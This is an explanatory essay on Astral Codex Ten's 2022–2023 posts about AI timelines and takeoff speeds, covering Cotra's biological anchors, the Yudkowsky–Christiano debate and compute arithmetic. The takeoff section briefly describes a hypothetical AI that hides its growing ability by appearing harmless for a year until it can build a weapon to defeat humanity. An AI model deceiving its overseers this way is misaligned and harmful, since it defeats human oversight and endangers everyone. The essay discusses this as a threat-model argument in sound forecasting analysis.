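# Astral Codex Ten on AI timelines and takeoff speeds, 2022 to 2023

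## What did Astral Codex Ten publish on AI timelines and takeoff, and what does a reader need to know first?

Astral Codex Ten is a blog by the American psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander on psychiatry, science, politics, forecasting and artificial intelligence. In 2022 and 2023 Alexander published three long posts on when advanced AI will arrive and how abruptly. Each explains and judges other people's work: a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy; an argument between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano; and a model by Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague.

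An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI or AGI will arrive. Transformative AI changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest economic effects to matching and then far exceeding humans, and takeoff speed depends on how long that period lasts. Two people might both expect AGI in 2040, but one thinks AI will be able to do a fifth of all jobs by 2030, while the other thinks it will still be a minor tool in 2039. They have the same timeline, but the takeoffs they expect differ in length by about a decade.

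### The author and the readers

"Scott Alexander" is a pen name made of the writer's first and middle names. Alexander wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 until June 2020, when he took it down because the New York Times planned to print his full name. He started Astral Codex Ten in January 2021. Both blogs are part of the rationalist community, a loose network that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and his website LessWrong and whose members are interested in better reasoning.

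Alexander is not a machine-learning researcher, and he is open about it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the first of the three posts, he calls his summary of Cotra "much-inferior" to the two existing ones he drew on, introduces a technical concept with "If I understand this correctly", and says he does not quite follow one of Cotra's arguments. He also put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and reported how the date changed. The posts are good at making arguments clear enough to test, but the original reports are the better authority on technical detail.

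Astral Codex Ten has a large, technical readership. *ACX Survey Results 2022* reports 7,341 responses to Alexander's reader survey, and *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981. A commenter on the blog who summarised the 2022 results put about 40% of respondents in tech and only 1% in psychology. About three quarters read without commenting. Respondents chose to fill in a long questionnaire, so they may not resemble the whole audience. The question list in *2022 ACX Survey Results* included the percent chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100.

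Readers argue under each post and in weekly open threads, where any subject is allowed. One such thread, preserved in a Hugging Face dataset, lists an unofficial subreddit (r/slatestarcodex, named after the old blog), a Discord server, a bulletin board and in-person meetups. Alexander sometimes uses readers' comments in later posts. In 2026, he used *Open Thread 422* to pass on a point about Cotra's estimate that he had not heard before, from a commenter named David Schneider-Joseph. He also draws on discussions elsewhere, and much of the first post consists of other people's replies to Yudkowsky on LessWrong and other sites.

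### The three posts and their dates

In late 2021 Yudkowsky held a series of written dialogues with other AI safety researchers, and Alexander set out to review them. He began with Yudkowsky's exchange with Richard Ngo about AI agents. The next instalment, on 23 February 2022, was *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*. It covers Cotra's 2020 report, which gave 2052 as the median date for transformative AI, and Yudkowsky's December 2021 rebuttal. Alexander adapted his subtitle from the rebuttal's title, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*.

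Astral Codex Ten published *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on 4 April 2022. It reviews a debate that was scattered over several blog posts and chat logs, and Alexander warns that he will tell it as if it had all happened at once. Readers need the originals to find out who was answering whom, and when.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, which is not part of the Yudkowsky series, followed on 20 June 2023. It returns to both earlier subjects, because Davidson extended Cotra's model to include what happens when AI starts to help with AI research.

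OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between the second post and the third. When Alexander wrote the first two, the best-known language models were OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and Codex, a related model that writes computer code. He joked that if human-level AI took no more computation than a human childhood, OpenAI should have hit on it by accident while making a GPT-4 prototype. Cotra's extrapolation implied that someone would spend a billion dollars on training one AI in 2025, which he thought was "starting to sound kind of absurd."

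OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Davidson's report appeared in January 2023, and when Alexander reviewed it on Astral Codex Ten that June, he already found parts of it dated. Davidson had guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034. Alexander called that "way too conservative" and wondered whether they already had. His review, the last of these posts, still predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024.

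In April 2025 Alexander co-wrote a forecast himself. *AI 2027* is a scenario that describes, month by month, how AI research is automated and leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the other co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The team credits Alexander with rewriting its material in an engaging style, so the forecasts owe more to his co-authors than to him. A commenter defending the scenario under Alexander's announcement at Astral Codex Ten wrote that its main thesis is that AI only needs to become good enough to do AI research, and after that the remaining problems get solved faster than people expect. The central idea of Davidson's model is similar.

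Alexander had therefore made a public forecast of his own by the time he wrote his later assessments of these debates. In one of these, the 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, which Jeremiah Prophet recorded for the blog's podcast (Prophet, 2026), he calls Cotra's report "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s".

### Two schools, and the debate of 2008

Alexander sorts most of the people in these posts into two schools. One gathered around Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a large funder in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Alexander wrote in 2022 that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and probably provided most of the money in AI safety, which is why a staff report on timelines could matter so much. The other school gathered around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute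 (MIRI), a small research organisation in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000.

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the Open Philanthropy school expects the rise of AI to be "gradual, multipolar, and potentially survivable", while the MIRI school expects it to be "sudden, singular, and catastrophic". "Multipolar" means that many companies and governments are involved.

These expectations lead to different plans. If the change is gradual, people will see it coming and can test slightly weaker systems before the strongest ones exist. But no single group will be in charge, so influence over governments and companies matters a lot. If the change is sudden, people will have little warning, and whoever builds the first such system needs a working theory of how to control it before building it.

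The labels are rough. Christiano, who speaks for the gradual side, ran his own research nonprofit at the time and had earlier worked at OpenAI. He was connected to Open Philanthropy through his help with Cotra's report (he and Cotra were engaged when Alexander wrote the first post, and married by the second). He told Alexander that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Carl Shulman, whose comments Alexander quotes at length, had links to both camps.

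The dispute predates both sets of documents. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog where both then wrote. Thousands of people followed the debate, including Alexander, who had discovered the rationalist community a few months earlier. Hanson expected gradual change, something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Mechanical gears made the steam engine possible, and the steam engine made the railway possible. After some decades the world was different, but nobody can name the day industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

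Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be uploads, digital copies of individual human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, this made Hanson's position less relevant, and "the gradualist torch" passed to Christiano, whose 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of the old arguments and added new ones.

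"Gradual" also came to mean something much faster. For Hanson it meant decades or longer. Davidson, whom Alexander counts on the gradual side, expects about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Alexander had been calling this sort of thing a "slow takeoff", but he retracts the phrase at the start of his 2023 post, comparing such a takeoff to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

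The word "slow" is also misleading because a believer in slow takeoff may well expect superintelligence sooner than a believer in fast takeoff does. If early AI speeds up AI research a little, and later AI speeds it up a lot, then any given level of ability comes sooner than it would if humans had done all the research unaided. Alexander points out in a footnote at Astral Codex Ten that even a sudden breakthrough, if one is coming, would arrive earlier if AI had already been helping with research.

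### Counting computation

Cotra and Davidson both forecast AI by forecasting computation, and a handful of units carry most of their reasoning.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.1. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. The two are easy to confuse in Alexander's posts, where the unit appears as FLOPs, FLOPS, FLOP/S and FLOs. He mentions a Japanese supercomputer that can do 10^17 FLOP/s. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a machine of that speed would perform a little under 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2022 used about that much, according to the figure in his Davidson post.

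An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold increase. Forecasters use orders of magnitude because the quantities are so uncertain that a factor of two matters little. Even for GPT-4, which was already on sale, estimates differed by about a factor of ten. OpenAI never published how much computation went into it, and Alexander uses 10^24 FLOP while noting that some estimates are closer to 10^25.

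Training compute is the computation used to build a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it afterwards. Training takes vastly more. According to Alexander, GPT-3 ran on a machine perhaps ten times better than an average desktop computer, but training it on such a machine would have taken tens to hundreds of years. OpenAI used supercomputers and finished in months. This gap is why a computer as fast as the brain would not be enough to produce an AI as capable as the brain. It also means that anyone with the hardware to train a model can run a great many copies of it at once.

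Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same result with less computation. Cotra's evidence came from the OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured the computation needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard. It fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving roughly every sixteen months. Cotra assumed a slower pace for human-level AI, with a halving every two to three years, reasoning that progress comes more easily in a simple, well-understood field like image recognition.

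Effective compute puts the two kinds of improvement into one number:

effective compute = physical computation × gain from algorithmic progress

If a laboratory uses ten times as much physical computation as before, and its methods have become four times as efficient, its effective compute has grown fortyfold, or by 1.6 orders of magnitude. In this formula, better methods and more hardware are interchangeable. The formula has no obvious place for a paradigm shift, meaning a fundamentally new approach to building AI rather than a more efficient version of the old one. Yudkowsky thinks AGI will probably come from such a shift.

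## Can the computing power of the brain tell us when transformative AI will come?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI ("TAI") with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. Nobody had trained such a system, so she based her estimates on biological quantities, called anchors: how much computation a brain does in a second, how much it does in a lifetime, and how much all animal brains did over the course of evolution.

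### From a brain to a training run

The figure for the brain comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Astral Codex Ten explains that a simple calculation also gives the middle of that range. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is worth perhaps one FLOP. Cotra then multiplied this by ten, because human technology tends to be less efficient than nature's, to get 10^16 FLOP/s for running a transformative AI.

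Three of her six anchors go from there to a training cost by extrapolating from existing neural networks:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows with the size of the model. The "horizon" is the number of seconds per data point, meaning how long the model has to act before it can learn whether it did well. That takes a second for a slot machine and might take ten years for founding a company. Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and uses three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. A horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much computation.

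The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or 32 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Alexander uses that number unchanged, but Cotra raised it about a thousandfold because AI models need far more experience than people do (GPT-3's training text would take about a hundred human lifetimes to read). She then gave less probability to any amount of computing that companies could already afford, because if that were enough, one of them would probably have built transformative AI already. The genome anchor assumes a model with only 750 million adjustable parameters, one for each byte in the human genome, but with a horizon of years.

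To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s, as a nematode worm might. The product is 10^41 FLOP. Alexander's 2022 post gives the same total, but he mistakenly writes 10^43 when paraphrasing Yudkowsky there, and 10^45 in his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*.

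| Anchor | Training FLOP, per Astral Codex Ten | Median training FLOP, per Cotra | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10% |

Most of Alexander's figures are too low, and those for the neural networks are too low by a factor of ten to a hundred. The weights add up to 90%, and he does not explain why. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not come this century.

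Cotra weighted each anchor by the probability that it is the right guide, and kept its wide spread of possible computing requirements instead of averaging the six. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticised this "ecumenical" approach in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. In ordinary Bayesian practice, two estimates of the same quantity combine into one narrower estimate that is closer to the more precise of the two. Cotra's mixture keeps the whole spread, which makes sense if the anchors are rival theories but not if they are several measurements of one thing.

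### When the budget meets the cost

A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make the training affordable. Hardware prices would halve about every 2.5 years, and the computation required would halve every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP.

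A simplified illustration, with a single training requirement of 10^33 FLOP, shows how these trends produce a date. Suppose that prices and algorithmic requirements each halve every 2.5 years, so that the cost halves every 1.25 years. With t as the number of years after 2020:

cost = $10^16 × 2^(−t/1.25)

budget = $10^9 × 2^((t−5)/2)

In 2030 the training run still costs $39 trillion, and the budget is under $6 billion. The budget first covers the cost around 2040, when the run costs about $150 billion and the budget is about $180 billion. If algorithms instead improve threefold every year and nothing else changes, the budget covers the cost around 2030.

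The date depends much less on the anchor. In the same example, a requirement ten times larger delays the crossing by only two and a half years, so anchors seventeen orders of magnitude apart could still give similar dates. Alexander noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to other forecasters' estimates, and this made him nervous.

Cotra's full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She also published conservative and aggressive versions. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the conservative version has a median of 2090 and gives a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036, while the aggressive version has a median of 2040 and gives a 45% chance by 2036. Her best guess for that year is 18%.

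Alexander put his own numbers into the spreadsheet. He cut maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, lengthened the halving time for hardware prices to 3.5 years, and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 1.5 years. His new weights were "20-20-0-20-20-20". He says he wanted more weight on the lifetime anchor and less on the genome, which fits only if the list runs from the anchor that requires the least compute to the one that requires the most. If so, he also doubled the weight on evolution. Because his weights total 100%, he removed Cotra's allowance for every anchor being too low.

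The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded at Astral Codex Ten that the changes "don't really do much". But he made all the changes at once, and the faster algorithms moved the date in the opposite direction from most of the others, so the test could not show which assumption the date depended on. Cotra's model also caps algorithmic gains at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. With a cap of three orders of magnitude, threefold yearly progress would end after about six years, and the lines in the illustration would cross around 2037 instead of 2030.

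### Is computation the right thing to measure?

Alexander illustrates his own doubt with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when ships will travel through space. The scientist reasons that the moon travels through space, so a ship as big as the moon, about 220 miles across (give or take an order of magnitude), should be able to as well. Ships reached 200 metres in 1858 and double in length every 18 years, so they will reach that size after 10.8 doublings, in 2052. The scientist's mistake is to measure size when he needs to know about rockets. Alexander admits that he fudged the numbers to get Cotra's year.

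Cotra answers that computation and understanding can substitute for each other. Somebody with no idea how to design a mind could in principle rerun evolution, and somebody with no idea how to play Go could search every possible game, though both would take an absurd amount of computation. Understanding reduces the amount needed, and her model already counts that as algorithmic progress. Alexander is not fully satisfied, because his Victorian could similarly argue that people could stand a big enough ship on its end and climb it into space.

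Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In 1988, the AI scientist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when computers would match the brain at 10^13 FLOP/s. Computers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra could say that Moravec overlooked the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake is more fundamental. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that people compare the two only because they understand neither.

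Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it showed insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power levels, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met these conditions. This is a good reply, but it shows only that computation had been a useful guide so far, not that a brain's worth of computation is enough for a mind.

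Yudkowsky's other main objection is that a rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent the paradigm shift he expects. He argued that if algorithms had become about fifty times more efficient since 2006, the methods of 2006 with fifty times the computing power should be able to do anything AI could do in 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because researchers in 2006 could barely train a network with several layers.

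Several people answered him on LessWrong, and Alexander reprinted the exchange at Astral Codex Ten. Carl Shulman argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress. More hardware also lets researchers run more experiments and find the methods that suit it. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a chatbot in the style of the 1960s program ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm benefits from extra computation only within a certain range. New algorithms extend the range, and much of their apparent contribution comes from the extra hardware they can use.

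Christiano offered measurements from chess to compare progress in software and hardware. With modern software, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about fifty times less computation than the winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. Software looks much more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not reach it on any practical amount of hardware. Charlie Steiner added that software might still change the hardware needed for AGI by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

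Xu's account explains how a trend in computation could continue when methods change. It also partly supports Yudkowsky's view, because it assumes that researchers find each new method soon after the hardware for it exists. Kosoy made this assumption explicit and asked why the relation between computation and performance should stay smooth across very different algorithms.

Karnofsky accepted that new approaches might appear but would not bet on one being dominant by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out in the report but still found its method useful. If one very expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable in a given year, somebody may well get there earlier by a cheaper route. That year is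 therefore a soft upper limit, provided the expensive route works at all.

Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-style models, scaled up with the training methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He still expected AGI well before 2050, because people would keep looking for better approaches. Alexander argued the opposite side on Open Philanthropy's behalf, saying that a new paradigm might take decades to find or need even more computation, and that Moravec's forecast had been too early, not too late. He also discussed Platt's Law, Yudkowsky's jibe that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away.

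### Alexander's verdict in 2022

The LessWrong exchange moved Alexander somewhat towards Cotra. Christiano's comparison of natural and human technologies impressed him because the gaps were usually a few orders of magnitude rather than unlimited. He also liked Shulman's idea that paradigms appear once there is enough hardware for them. Still, his praise was faint: "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". Other forecasts and surveys had already led him to expect AGI around the middle of the century, so Cotra's median of 2052 gave him little reason to change his view.

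Alexander did not adopt Yudkowsky's view either. Yudkowsky had declined to give a probability distribution, and Alexander compared adopting his position to updating towards a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it. He also doubted that the disagreement mattered much in practice, because funders would pay for any promising safety research, whether it needed five years or thirty.

### Why 2052 now looks too late

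In his February 2026 retrospective, Alexander says that Cotra's premises held up very well but that her date was about twenty years too late. Nobody had built AGI yet, so he was comparing her forecast with newer ones, including a rerun of Davidson's model that gives 2030. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. Over ten years, that difference compounds to nearly five orders of magnitude.

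Alexander uses the figure 3.6 both for the annual growth in effective compute that Cotra expected and for the annual growth in physical compute that Epoch measured. Multiplying Epoch's figure by 3.0 for algorithms gives roughly 10.7. Both uses can be correct. If Cotra expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, her total of 3.6 implies 2.8-fold growth in physical compute, and algorithms account for about three quarters of her error on a logarithmic scale. But her long-run assumptions about prices and spending multiply to only about 1.9 a year, or 2.4 with algorithms included, and algorithms then account for a little over half of the error. They are the largest single error either way, though Alexander's account may make the others look smaller than they were.

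Algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% Cotra assumed. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of her model. She had also assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study found, because she thought the task was too easy to be typical. Alexander says later research suggested the opposite, that gains are slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and fast at the frontier. Even the study's own rate would have left her estimate far too low, because halving the computing power needed every sixteen months is an improvement of only 68% a year.

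Alexander thinks that correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close to current views. That is right only if Cotra's ceiling on total progress is also removed. She allowed her medium-horizon anchor three orders of magnitude of progress for the whole century, and at threefold a year, six years would use up nearly all of it.

Estimates like the 200% are disputed. Researchers at MIT FutureTech report in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. Most of the innovations they tested had small effects that did not depend on scale, and together these gave less than a tenfold gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that five well-known refinements together gave less than a 1.5-fold gain. If this is right, much of the progress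 that forecasters credit to better algorithms depends on having more hardware, as Shulman and Xu had suggested, and the two factors in effective compute are not really separate.

Using outside forecasters' inputs would not have fixed the model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used predictions about hardware costs, spending and algorithms made in a forecasting tournament by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Replacing Cotra's inputs with their median answers moved the model's date for transformative AI to about 2090.

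### What the critics got right

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the report was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it did, even the computation needed to rerun evolution would eventually become affordable. Alexander answers in the retrospective that every forecast has background assumptions and that the report was still useful for calculating a date. Nostalgebraist picked the wrong parameter, but he saw that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He also mentioned, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

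Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest to finding the fault in advance. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he objected that the model used single fixed values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices, instead of distributions that change over time. Cotra had put her uncertainty mainly into the anchors, where a tenfold error shifts the forecast by a few years, and too little into the growth rates, where errors compound. After further discussion, Hobbhahn's own median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

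Cotra soon revised her forecast as well. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence in training with short horizons, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. Faster algorithms were not among the main reasons. A commenter on the post asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year. Cotra moved the date about half as far as Alexander now thinks was needed, and largely for other reasons.

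Current forecasts suggest Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late. Alexander does not think the new paradigm has come. He counts only one relevant break since 2020, around 2024, when AI companies began letting models do more computation while answering, and he considers it too small to be what Yudkowsky meant. He credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AGI will come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeds quickly or because somebody finds something better first. Yudkowsky allowed for the first possibility in 2021, when he wrote that deep learning might remain the leading method to the end, but only if the end came before 2030. His general direction therefore holds up, but Cotra was the better guide on whether scaling would stall soon after GPT-3, as he suspected it would.

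In December 2025 Yudkowsky reopened the matter with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had held badly mistaken timelines, reached them by invalid reasoning, let them control funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner views. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but keep quiet about it, because they feared drawing others into building AI without convincing them of the danger.

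Others replied that Open Philanthropy had put a lot of effort into preparing for AGI within two decades when almost nobody else took the idea seriously. Cotra's estimate of an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 supports them to some extent, since a funder can act on that probability without expecting the outcome. Alexander says she gave a probability of under 10% to the dates that forecasters now find most likely, which is harder to defend.

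## Will AI transform the world gradually or suddenly?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined "gradual" through a prediction about economic growth. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The slower doubling has to finish first because an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years ending at that moment.

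For an economy that doubles every T years:

annual growth = 2^(1/T) − 1

World output now grows about 2.8% a year, which doubles it every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting several years of growth at about seven times today's rate before the world reaches 35 times today's rate. He thought it would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to get from AI that could bring 50% growth to AI that could bring 100%. In *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarises it, Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. On that scale, Christiano's "slow takeoff" is moderate.

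His main reason is that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If AI that transforms the economy is possible, somewhat weaker AI should also be very valuable, and with many people trying, somebody will build and sell it first. He also points out that British GDP did not jump suddenly at the Industrial Revolution and that chess programs improved steadily for decades.

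Alexander points to the researcher Katja Grace for more examples of smooth progress, but her group also found ten events that caused large, well-supported jumps across 38 technological trends. The group had looked for trends likely to contain such jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this and still estimated a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, because he saw nothing ahead in AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb.

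A theory of control prepared in advance would help in a sudden takeoff, while political influence and experience with weaker systems would help in a gradual one. Alexander ends with the view of Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, who finds the gradual world possibly more frightening. Raemon argues that plans made now could be useless by the time anyone can carry them out, because partly transformative AI will have changed the situation, and that "dumb, boring" systems might kill everyone before a superintelligence exists.

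### Why growth might give no warning

Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in a chat on 14 September 2021, and Christiano joined him there that night. Alexander quotes both men accurately but out of order. The passages he introduces with "Paul answers" come from the 2018 essay, so Christiano wrote them three years before the objections they seem to answer.

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He gave two reasons why output might not speed up first, even if AI improved smoothly. One is regulation, since AI may be able to drive cars or design vaccines years before governments allow it to. Yudkowsky has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. The other is deception, which Alexander illustrates with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs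 an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, so its best strategy is to appear harmless for a year, during which the economic statistics show nothing unusual.

He also denied that AI itself would improve smoothly, because some inventions have no weaker forerunner. A year before Hiroshima, nobody had a bomb a tenth as powerful that was built on most of the same ideas, and no cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business the year before Bitcoin. Christiano replied that new inventions usually work too poorly at first to matter and become important only as an industry grows around them, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. He regarded the bomb as the extreme case, but even that took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

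Yudkowsky had a better example in the game of Go. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's program AlphaZero was about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then recalculated and got about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously spent on Go. Alexander reports this explanation but omits Christiano's concession about the size of the jump. Much of Christiano's case therefore depends on investment, since he expects few such jumps in AI as a whole because companies will spend heavily on every part of it.

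### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence comes from biology. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees with no dramatic result, then roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who took over the planet. OpenAI made GPT-3 about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Perhaps most increases of that kind bring modest gains, but one of them brings an enormous gain.

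Alexander converts this to a timescale for AI. Seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, out of about 500 million years of animal evolution. He counts AI research as starting with the Dartmouth conference, which he dates to 1955 (it was held in 1956), about 67 years before his post.

(7 million ÷ 500 million) × 67 years ≈ 0.94 years

A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output. If human-level AI followed within a year, there would be no time for output to double over four years. Alexander calls this comparison with evolution "very very unlikely and forced", and it is, because engineers don't have to follow evolution's proportions.

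Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology. Chimpanzees gain little from doing science, so evolution left their potential for it undeveloped until it happened on circumstances where a little more of that ability helped an animal survive. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies want useful intelligence from the start, so they should not miss such an easy gain for long.

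Yudkowsky accepted that this could change the shape of the curve. But he pointed out that evolution selected humans for making hand axes and outwitting each other, not for nuclear engineering, and the same brains could still build reactors. Alexander takes this as a partial concession and says Christiano convinced him not to give the analogy much weight.

Alexander leaves out a stronger argument from the transcript. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be enough to open up many skills at once. That is true whatever evolution was selecting for. But the argument does not show when AI developers would find the equivalent change, and Christiano expects them to find it early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. The analogy shows only that a jump is possible, so Alexander was right to give it little weight.

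### Mediocre before great

The argument Yudkowsky cares about most is that AI will improve AI. He had once imagined asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil whether chips would still take a year and a half to double in density if their designers thought a million times faster. On simple arithmetic it would take 47 seconds. (Alexander's figure of 0.000015 years is ten times too long.)

Christiano agrees that this feedback will lead to runaway growth, but he says AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In the chat he described AI that doubles the speed of research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year. Growth would still become explosive on his gradual view, but people would first see AI research running at twice its normal speed.

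Yudkowsky replied with the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many further neutrons each neutron releases on average. If the number is 0.999, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out, but if it is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing. He noted that an almost-critical reactor did exist before the first critical one, "one hour earlier".

Alexander found the comparison confusing. Improvements don't get lost the way neutrons do, so he thought any AI that could keep improving itself would count as critical. He imagined Elon Musk, immortal and with a computer for a brain, working alone on his own intelligence. If the first breakthrough takes a year and adds one IQ point, the second might come sooner, because Musk is now slightly smarter, or later, because he has used up the easiest idea.

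The threshold Alexander could not find depends on whether each breakthrough takes less or more time than the one before. Suppose the first takes a year. If each later one takes 10% less time than the last, any number of them will take under ten years in total. If each takes 10% longer, Musk makes only 18 in half a century. Yudkowsky is right that a small difference in returns can determine whether progress fizzles or explodes.

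But growth doesn't have to be sudden once the threshold is passed. If each neutron leads to 1.001 neutrons in the next round, a reaction needs 693 rounds to double. That takes a tiny fraction of a second in a bomb, but if a round of AI improvement takes a month, doubling at the same rate takes 58 years. A sudden takeoff requires either very short rounds or returns well above the threshold, and the comparison gives no reason to expect either.

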